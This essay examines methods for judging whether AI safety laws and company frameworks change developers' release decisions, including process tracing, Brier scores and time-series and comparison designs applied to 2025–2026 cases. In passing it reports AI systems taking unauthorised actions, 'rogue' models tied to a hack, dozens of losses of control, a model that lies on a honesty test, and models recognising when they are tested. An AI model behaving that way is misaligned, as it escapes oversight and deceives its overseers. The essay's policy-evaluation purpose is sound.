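The hardest test of a safety case is whether its predictions hold after release, and ratings such as "very low" are nearly impossible to check against what happens. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low" in June. By August it had raised its rating for such risks to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Because neither rating is a number, nobody can say whether the June rating was wrong.

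Claims about detection are easier to test. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar of Texas states that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic had predicted in February that it would notice any such incident within a week, anyone could now see that it was wrong.

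Developers could put probabilities on predictions like this one, and evaluators could grade them with a Brier score. The evaluator squares the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it did not), then averages the squares. A perfect score is 0. If a developer makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and seven come true, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if it had answered 50% every time. A score of 0.25 would be a good reason to distrust the developer's next claim that a risk is "very low", though a good score on everyday failures would not prove that it can estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

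## Can release decisions be traced to a rule?

Evaluators can trace some release decisions to a developer's own framework with reasonable confidence. Tracing a decision to a law is much harder, and the public record doesn't clearly show that a law changed any of the six decisions discussed below. AI laws may still have an effect, mainly by stopping companies from weakening their existing safeguards.

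Tests, incident counts and safety cases can show that a company's conduct changed. To find out why, an evaluator has to reconstruct how people at the company reached a particular decision, a method political scientists call process tracing. The evaluator lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left in the record, and looks for it.

### Evidence that a rule mattered

Suppose the hypothetical law on testing for biological weapons is in force. A developer plans to release a model on 1 March but releases it on 22 March with a new filter. If the law caused the change, the evaluator should find a worrying test result from before 1 March and messages linking it to the filter. If the developer was waiting for computing capacity, the evaluator should find that chips arrived late and that staff had finished the filter weeks earlier. If a large customer insisted on the filter,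 there should be emails or contract terms about it. More than one explanation can be true, so the evaluator asks whether the release would have gone differently without the law.

If the law made a difference, somebody involved in the decision must have known about it. If the staff first heard of it in April, it can't explain what they did in March. But finding that they knew proves little, since staff at any large developer would probably know about such a law whether or not it affected their decisions. Checking for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true is called a hoop test, because the explanation has to get through the hoop to remain plausible.

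Other evidence would rarely exist unless the law had made a difference. For example, one memo might approve the 1 March release and a second withdraw that approval because the required test found a problem. Looking for such evidence is called a smoking-gun test. Finding both memos would nearly settle whether the law made a difference, but their absence would mean little because people often make such decisions in meetings.

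The table puts invented figures on the two examples, for an evaluator who starts out 50% confident that the law mattered.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the law mattered | Chance if it did not | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff knew about the law before they decided | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Memos that approve the release, then withdraw approval because of the test | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

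The EU's Code of Practice could also produce strong evidence that a rule changed a developer's behavior. According to Kodama and Chen, it recommends that testers get at least 20 business days with a model before release. If a developer that used to give outside testers a week began giving them exactly 20 business days, the number would be hard to explain without the Code. If a developer released a model everywhere except Europe, that would also suggest that European law had mattered, but anyone assessing the regulation would have to rule out privacy and competition law before attributing the decision to the AI Act.

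### Six decisions

The verdicts below concern only whether a rule influenced the decision, not whether the decision was a good one.

| Decision | Rule or threshold cited | What changed | Main rival explanations | Strength of the evidence for a rule's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Weapons threshold in its own framework | New filters and tighter security | Leaders' own worries about weapons; reputation | Fairly strong for the framework, very weak for any law |
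| xAI releases Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Its own limit on how often a model may lie | Nothing | Commercial pressure; a belief that the limit did not apply | Strong evidence that the limit did not stop the release |
| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk in cybersecurity (February 2026) | "High" threshold in its own framework | Cybersecurity safeguards, but not others that critics said it owed | Fear of misuse; reputation | Moderate for the framework, weak for SB 53 |
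| OpenAI pauses training (July 2026) | None | Training stopped for a time | Shock at the Hugging Face hack | Weak |
| Anthropic holds back new frontier models from general release (announced November 2026) | An internal standard for misuse filters | Later launches | Political pressure; reputation | Weak to moderate for the standard, weak for any law |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run (November 2026) | "A higher standard" of alignment and security | A delay of at least six weeks | Investors, politics, critics, the normal training schedule | Weak for any published rule |

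### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 the company released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous questions about weapons. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, adding filters that check questions and answers as users chat and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need longer to copy them and staff would have more time to notice.

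The design of these safeguards is good evidence that the framework influenced them. The filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the security controls are meant mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers other than governments. ASL-3 sets the same limits, and a company acting on a general worry about misuse would have had no obvious reason to choose them.

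The timing is also consistent with a rule having prompted the safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that staff expected a later model to reach the threshold, so the company began work on the safeguards when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

It is less clear whether the framework required the safeguards or only allowed them. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it called the step proactive. But by Anthropic's summary, the framework also requires ASL-3 if the company has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment around this release. One commenter wondered whether calling the safeguards "precautionary and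 provisional" meant Anthropic had technically kept its word.

The most serious rival explanation is that the framework and the decision had the same cause. If Anthropic's leaders were already worried about biological weapons, that worry might have led them both to write the framework and to add the filters. The framework would clearly have mattered if a manager had wanted to launch without the filters and lost the argument because the framework forbade it, but Anthropic's announcement describes no such dispute.

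An AI law probably did not cause the decision. Newsom signed SB 53 four months later, and the announcement cites only Anthropic's own framework. The company may have been preparing for European duties that began that August, but nothing in the announcement suggests this.

### When critics say a developer broke its framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two risk levels, "High" and "Critical". In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI activated the safeguards for that level even though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. This suggests the framework had some influence, though any company selling a powerful programming tool has reasons to stop criminals from using it.

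The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out other safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had also broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

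OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure it. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

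The dispute is weak evidence about SB 53's influence. OpenAI had explained its interpretation before the accusation, in the safety report it released with the model. A company might do that because it was worried about fines or only because it was worried about its critics. Legal advice from before the launch could show which concern motivated OpenAI, but companies rarely publish such advice.

Two other companies gave similar answers to accusations. Gallagher describes both cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writing on behalf of the Midas Project, so the account comes from one side of the argument. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

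In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said Google had run additional ones.

OpenAI said a condition was unmet, xAI said its model was the wrong type, and Google at first said its model was not new. A framework this open to interpretation may affect how a company explains a release more than whether the company releases the model.

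xAI's next steps are harder to interpret. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on MASK, just inside the limit. Staff may have trained the model until it passed, in which case the limit did influence xAI, or the score may be a coincidence. If many models scored just inside the limit and almost none just outside it, coincidence would be a poor explanation.

### Pauses that followed incidents

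The argument over OpenAI's framework resumed after the Hugging Face hack in July. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI pledges to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the models had probably reached it. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, and promised a technical report. The head of the Midas Project, one of the critics, conceded that the framework's wording left room for dispute.

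OpenAI paused training, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the framework had caused the pause, an evaluator would expect to find a record that someone had assessed, before the pause began, whether the models were Critical. Without such a record, the pause is better evidence that an embarrassing incident can change a decision than that a framework can.

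Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026). The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such steps but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictable rules would also be easier to evaluate, because anyone could check whether a company slowed down when it had promised to.

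### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced, among other decisions, that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse filters. The filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause followed a rule if staff had written that standard down before testing the filters, but it was a judgement about one case if they settled on the standard after seeing the results.

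Anthropic had also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company needed time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Several other explanations are possible.

| Explanation | What fits it | What the record should contain if it is true |
|---|---|---|
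| Security and alignment were not good enough | Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional staff from building models to safety work | An assessment from before the decision, and a start date that depends on specific fixes |
| Investors and reputation | Its shares began trading on 19 November, and critics had just declared it unsafe | Plans for the announcement that are older than the assessment |
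| Politics | Voters had turned against AI in the midterm elections, and Amodei wants a new law | Messages that link the delay to the new Congress |
| Discoveries about encryption | Rumours of a breakthrough spread the weekend before | Messages about cryptography from before the decision |
| The normal training schedule | The company may have just finished pretraining other models | An earlier schedule with no pretraining run in those weeks |

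Most of these rival motives come from Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), and Johnson describes the election. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) made the suggestion about the training schedule. Another reader replied that faking a delay would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

Public evidence weakens some of these explanations a little. Amodei had called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he did not invent the idea for the stock market debut. The rumours about encryption spread after Anthropic had made the decision, so they could not have prompted it, though the underlying research could have. Nolan reports that Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours and that some experts consider parts of them exaggerated or mistaken.

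Observers often treat a decision as sincere when it hurts the company making it, but it is unclear how much this delay hurt Anthropic. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This doesn't prove that Anthropic delayed training to please investors, since nobody could be sure how they would react. Moving staff away from building models is probably better evidence of sincerity, because it slows the company's main business for longer.

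Even if the delay was sincere, the evidence that a rule caused it is weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Nine months later, it still delayed a training run for six weeks. A company can evidently slow down for that long without a published rule that requires it.

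January will provide a further test of Amodei's claim that security was the reason for the delay. He has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. If the security work runs late and training still starts on schedule, his claim will be harder to believe. A longer delay that clearly cost the company money would support it.

### Six weeks or three days?

Tracing a decision to its cause doesn't show how much the decision mattered. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

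In Anthropic's other experiment, which may have a larger effect, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figure isn't independent confirmation, because they used the AI Futures Project's model.

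These estimates measure time, not risk. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, the delay could reduce risk considerably if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, but it will be worth very little if the company fixes nothing. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how long the company waited and what it did with the time.

### Would developers have had the safeguards anyway?

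Most frontier developers already had frameworks when SB 53 made them compulsory in January 2026, so the law's main added effect may be to stop companies from abandoning them. That effect is visible only when a company tries to drop a commitment, which may be rare. If six developers each had an independent 10% chance per year of trying to drop an important safeguard, none would try in 53% of years, and even a perfect law would have no visible effect in those years.

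Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, a real retreat that SB 53 did not prevent. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The pledge was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had not submitted for legal compliance, so dropping the pledge did not break the law.

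The compliance document is the clearest trace of SB 53 in any of these cases, because Anthropic wrote it specifically for the law. Unfortunately, the law produced a second document with weaker promises. Gallagher argues that Anthropic treated the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments. Ordinary legal caution could also explain the choice, since a company that can be fined for breaking its promises has good reason not to make the most ambitious ones enforceable. Either way, making frameworks binding can discourage companies from promising much in them.

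SB 53 probably didn't cause the retreat. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Both explanations concern competition, which suggests that a law could help, because a rule that applied equally to every developer would remove part of the competitive pressure.

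To see whether a law discourages companies from weakening their promises, an evaluator could compare promises inside a legally binding framework with promises outside it. Suppose a company has ten of each, and over two years it weakens one of the binding promises and five of the others. This would suggest the law protects the binding ones, but companies choose which promises to make binding, and they will tend to choose those they expect to keep anyway. Internal drafts would be better evidence, especially one in which staff propose dropping a binding safeguard and a lawyer tells them they can't.

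### What the record leaves out

Companies write most of the record that evaluators depend on and choose how much of it to publish. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them by the time California sued. The state had subpoenaed the company, which most evaluators cannot do.

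Employees are another source. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects California staff who tell the authorities about violations of the law, including breaches of a developer's own framework. But whistleblowers are more likely to reveal that a company broke a rule than that it followed one, so an evaluator who relied on them would hear mostly about failures.

Announcements have the opposite bias. A company has good reason to publicise a cautious decision, and it may cite a rule to make the decision sound principled. Staff who know that evaluators will read their memos can also tailor them to that audience. Evidence from before a decision therefore deserves more weight than a later explanation, and evidence unflattering to the company deserves more weight than flattering evidence.

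Some of a rule's effects leave no record. If engineers know that a framework forbids a certain kind of release, they may never propose one, just as offshore operators fixed some problems before the regulator could object. Interviews can reveal some of these effects, but people are poor judges of what they would have done under different rules.

Developers could make release decisions much easier to trace to a rule by recording their plans before testing a model. A company would give an auditor a sealed note listing the planned release date and safeguards, and the test results that would change either one. After the release, the auditor would compare the note with what happened and ask about each difference while the people involved still remembered the reasons. If the note showed that the company had planned to release the model without a filter, and the company added one after a test required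 by law, the auditor would have good evidence that the law had changed the decision.

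## Why does rapid model turnover spoil before-and-after comparisons?

Frontier models change so quickly that a before-and-after comparison will rarely show what an AI law did. This method involves measuring some aspect of safety for several years and checking whether it changed when the law took effect. It works well for many public health laws, and it is tempting for AI laws because tracing release decisions one at a time is slow and depends on records that companies rarely publish.

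### The standard design

In an interrupted time series, researchers measure an outcome at regular intervals and fit a trend to the period before a rule. They then extend that trend past the rule's start date, as an estimate of the counterfactual, and compare it with what happened. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method using Italy's ban on smoking in public places. In slightly adapted form, their equation is:

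Y = β0 + β1 × T + β2 × X + β3 × (T − T0) × X

Y is the outcome, T is the time since the study began, and T0 is the time at which the rule takes effect. X is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. The four coefficients are:

- β0, the level at the start of the study
- β1, the trend before the rule
- β2, the jump when the rule takes effect
- β3, the change of slope afterwards

The Italian study counted hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, over 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 admissions a month. The heart risk from secondhand smoke fades soon after exposure ends, so the researchers expected an immediate jump and left out β3. Admissions were 11% lower than the earlier trend implied (95% confidence interval 7.5% to 13.6%).

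The ban suited the method because it began on a single day, 10 January 2005, and should have had a quick effect. But Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that Italian hospitals had been adopting a new diagnostic test since 2000, which might have changed how many heart attacks doctors recorded. Nearly every new model release creates the same kind of problem for someone evaluating an AI law.

### Eight releases for four coefficients

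If an evaluator gets one observation from each major release, four releases before a law and four after give eight observations from which to estimate four coefficients. With evenly spaced releases, the jump would have to be about four times the typical scatter around the trend to be statistically significant. With the 59 months of Italian data, a jump about as large as the scatter would be enough.

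OpenAI's releases around 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, can serve as a test case for the design. The scores below come from the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines many tests into one scale.

| Before SB 53 | Score | After SB 53 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 |
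| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 149.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 161.1 |

Fitting the equation to these scores gives a jump of 2.4 points on 1 January, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 6.6. There is no reason to think a transparency law made OpenAI's models more capable, so this tests the method rather than SB 53. At the recent pace of progress, the interval runs from a loss of about six weeks' progress to a gain of nearly six months'. The estimated change in slope is even less certain, at 4.7 ± 12 points a year.

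A real safety measure would probably do worse, since few use as many tests as this index. Successive models from one company also share training methods and safeguards, so eight releases provide less information than eight independent observations would.

### A steep and uneven trend

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without that training had improved by 6 points a year. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, one month before that release. An evaluator who fitted the equation to the index before and after the Act would find that the slope more than doubled, although the Act had nothing to do with it. If the outcome were the number of dangerous tasks a model can complete, the Act might appear to have made AI more dangerous.

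Even the date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, and found that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing faster in October. If analysts can't agree on when a well-measured trend changed, an evaluator will struggle to show that a law changed a poorly measured one.

Extending the trend is also risky. For 12 November 2026, Epoch's trend implied a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress at the earlier pace. If a law had taken effect that month, its evaluator could easily have mistaken the difference for an effect of the law.

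### New systems and new tests

An outcome measure can keep its name while its meaning changes. For example, the share of harmful requests that a company's best model refuses means something different once the model can work unsupervised for hours instead of mainly answering questions. Companies also sell the same model in different forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. An evaluator who wants one safeguard score per release must choose between them, and could create a large jump in the score by choosing differently from one year to the next.

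Tests also become outdated quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. Once scores get that high, researchers replace the test, often with one of a different difficulty. The replacement may also be poor. In the same issue, Epoch reported that it rated three of the four benchmarks it graded as flawed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that models have become better at recognising tests, so keeping an old test doesn't fully solve the problem either.

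Evaluators could retest old models with new tests, but companies often withdraw old models, and a law can prompt them to. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face notice announcing the withdrawal of two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act. Anyone who had downloaded those versions could still test them. But outsiders can't test a closed model such as GPT-5 once its developer withdraws it, because only the developer holds the weights.

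### When does "after" begin?

The Italian smoking ban took effect all at once, but the AI Act is taking effect in stages over several years. It entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could fine the developers of those models from August 2026, and lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

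Frontier models are replaced much faster. In the year between the start of the duties and the start of the fines, eight models set new records on Epoch's index. From September 2024 to June 2026, a record lasted less than eight weeks on average. No model stayed at the frontier long enough for an evaluator to observe it there both before the duties started and after the fines did.

With several plausible start dates, an evaluator could try each one and report the most impressive result. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide before looking at the outcome whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or a delayed effect, because otherwise they are more likely to mistake chance for an effect. Evaluators of the AI Act should fix the start date in advance for the same reason. They can model a slow phase-in as a gradual change of slope, but with eight observations they would find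 it hard to distinguish from a change in the pace of AI progress.

### Rules that follow a peak

Governments often tighten rules just after something goes badly wrong. In September 2026, amid alarm over that year's AI incidents, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Incidents may now fall even if the new plans achieve nothing, because more ordinary periods tend to follow unusually bad ones, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

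Suppose AI developers have an average of four serious incidents a quarter, the incidents occur independently, and the underlying risk never changes. Suppose also that a governor tightens the rules after any quarter with eight or more. Chance alone produces such a quarter about 5% of the time, and the average count in those quarters is 8.7. The average in the next quarter is still four, so the average count falls by 54% after the governor tightens the rules, even though the new rules have no effect.

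If the rule does prevent 25% of incidents, the next quarter will have three on average. The evaluator would then credit the rule with a 65% fall instead of 25%.

The usual solution is to compare the later period with a long average from before the peak. No such average exists for the incidents of 2026, because developers had barely begun to look for them. Many of OpenAI's cases came from particular training runs, so the peak probably wasn't just bad luck, but incidents would still fall when those runs ended, even without regulation. OpenAI had also announced tighter isolation by late August, before Newsom's order, so an evaluator who compares June with December could credit the order with earlier improvements.

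### What repeated studies have found

No published study appears to have used an interrupted time series to evaluate a frontier AI safety law. The closest thing to a long-running measure of company practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition's results.

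| Edition | Average score | Companies | Questions | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Original 100 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | Revised | Researchers gathered it for six companies; the other seven submitted reports |

The average transparency score rose sharply and then collapsed, but the researchers changed how they measured it each time. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing new information in reports that the researchers had requested. That gain in transparency was real, but the study caused it, not a law. In 2025 the researchers revised the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which partly explains the fall in the average.

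Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes the effect of adding new companies, but not the effect of revising the questions. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by 2. The most convincing evidence of declining openness comes from individual disclosures. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The company became less open on those points, whatever else changed in the index. This does not show whether any law made a difference, and three yearly averages are too few to estimate four coefficients.

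Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act up to September 2026 and found relevant ones on 1,394 of more than 4.2 million description pages, or 0.033%. There is no earlier count to compare this with, and a developer can comply with the Act without mentioning it. Their data also include 132 dated records of changes that mention the Act, which a researcher could sort by month. But with so few records, one active user can distort the result. For example, one user wrote ten of the 15 discussion threads that alleged violations.

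*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) offers a more promising way to build a long series. It describes an automated system in which several language models score the public documentation of hundreds of models against one set of criteria. Documents are easier to preserve than models, so researchers could score documents from 2024 and 2027 in the same way, provided they used the same language models as graders or rescored the old documents whenever they changed graders. The scores would still measure companies' documentation rather than their conduct.

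### Can evaluators repair the comparison?

Developers could keep old models available to approved testers. UK AISI's study of Mythos 5 showed the value of this by putting eight models of different ages through the same hacking challenges. But to judge safeguards, a developer would also have to preserve the filters, monitoring and tools that surrounded each model. Even if a filter worked well in 2025, it might fail against tricks that attackers invented in 2026. Retesting therefore shows which safeguards are stronger against today's attackers, but not exactly how much protection people had in 2025.

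Running old and new tests side by side for a while would prevent some false trends. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 80% of attacks in 2025 and 95% in 2026. Testers then switch to a harder test, on which the 2027 filter blocks 75%, so the filter appears to have got worse. If they had also run the harder test on the 2026 filter and it had blocked only 60%, they would know that the filter had improved. Epoch AI uses overlapping results from more than three dozen tests to place models on its index. Safety tests would need similar overlaps across several models, since a link based on one model could depend on that model's quirks.

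Another option is to compare safeguards on models of similar capability. GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Mini, from March 2026, have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, so an evaluator could use them to compare OpenAI's safeguards before and after SB 53 took effect, with general capability roughly constant. The match is imperfect because the two models might differ in biology or hacking skill, and a company may protect a small, cheap model differently from its best one.

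Relative measures can also hide growing danger. If a model without safeguards would pose 10 units of risk and its safeguards remove half, 5 units remain. If a later model would pose 100 units and its safeguards remove 80%, 20 remain. The safeguards have improved, but the remaining risk is four times as large. An evaluator should report both the share of risk removed and the risk that remains.

The most practical fix is to study release decisions instead of models, because evaluators can ask the same questions about every launch, however much the models change. They can ask whether the developer finished the promised tests before release, how long outside testers had, and whether a bad result changed the plan. The answers would be evidence about developers' conduct rather than about risk. Epoch's data list about 30 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI released between January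 and mid-August 2026, in 26 launches. That is far more than four observations, although launches by the same company are not independent.

Company routines can supply even more observations. If a developer recorded each week how quickly it fixed known ways around its filters, two years of data before a law and two years after would give about 208 observations, and the record would continue as models were replaced. But developers have to start recording before the law applies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers that don't already keep such records have less than a month to collect any data from before it. Even with a long series, evaluators would want a comparison group to rule out other causes.

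## Which comparison and experimental designs could work for AI rules?

Regulators could learn most about AI rules by randomising parts of them, such as which models get an extra audit. A good natural comparison group would consist of developers that resemble the regulated companies but aren't covered by the rule. Such groups are scarce because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they sell most of them around the world.

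### Comparing places and dates

When a law applies in one place but not in another, evaluators often compare how much each place changed, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose factory injuries fall by 30% in a state with a new safety law and by 10% in a neighboring state without one. If injuries in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points.

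AI laws seem to suit this method because they start at different times, in August 2025 in the EU, January 2026 in California and January 2027 in New York. Illinois has two start dates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblower duties and a duty to disclose information to the state begin in January 2027, and duties on frameworks and audits begin in January 2028.

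Difference-in-differences mostly fails because a developer normally trains one model and protects it the same way everywhere. Suppose a developer's filter stops 70% of attacks in both California and Texas in 2025, and 90% in both in 2026. The estimated effect of California's law is zero, even if the law caused the whole improvement.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. They can both be right, because the laws differ on paper but a company may follow the strictest one everywhere. If it does, evaluators can't compare how it behaves under different rules. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, worry that governments learn less from each other once their rules become uniform.

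The start dates also coincide with other changes. CSIS reports that in 2026 a federal testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it already did with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June the White House created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. New York's law and the first Illinois duties start on the same day, a month before the White House deadline for minimum internal standards.

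Comparisons between places could still work for duties that apply only locally, such as SB 53's whistleblower protections for staff in California. An evaluator could compare how often a company's staff in California and elsewhere raise safety concerns, before and after January 2026. The numbers would probably be small, and the company would have to share them, but both groups would work for the same employer on similar models.

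### Just above and just below a threshold

Evaluators can also use a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above and just below a legal threshold. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, should be much like one trained with slightly less, so a sudden difference in safeguards at that point would suggest that the law caused it. The design works only if there are many models close to the threshold, the measurements are accurate, and developers don't choose which side they are on.

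AI currently offers none of these. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from 12 developers above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that could be above or below it. Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were estimated to exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's plausible range for Claude Opus 4 runs from half to twice California's threshold, so that model may have been below it.

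These estimates are rough because developers often keep secret how much computation they use for training. When Epoch infers the amount from a model's test scores, the result is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, few companies have publicly disclosed crossing California's threshold.

The revenue threshold is no more helpful. SB 53's heavier duties apply to companies with revenues above $500 million a year. An earlier version of the bill set the line at $100 million, but legislators raised it to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly. Companies with revenues between those figures would be a natural comparison group only if they had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which probably few companies of that size can afford.

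Developers can also try to stay below a compute threshold. One might stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations, or shift computation into later stages that a law does not count. To close the second loophole, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. Many models clustered just below a threshold would be decent evidence that the rule had changed developers' conduct, but the clustering would ruin a comparison between developers above and below the threshold, because those below would have chosen to be there.

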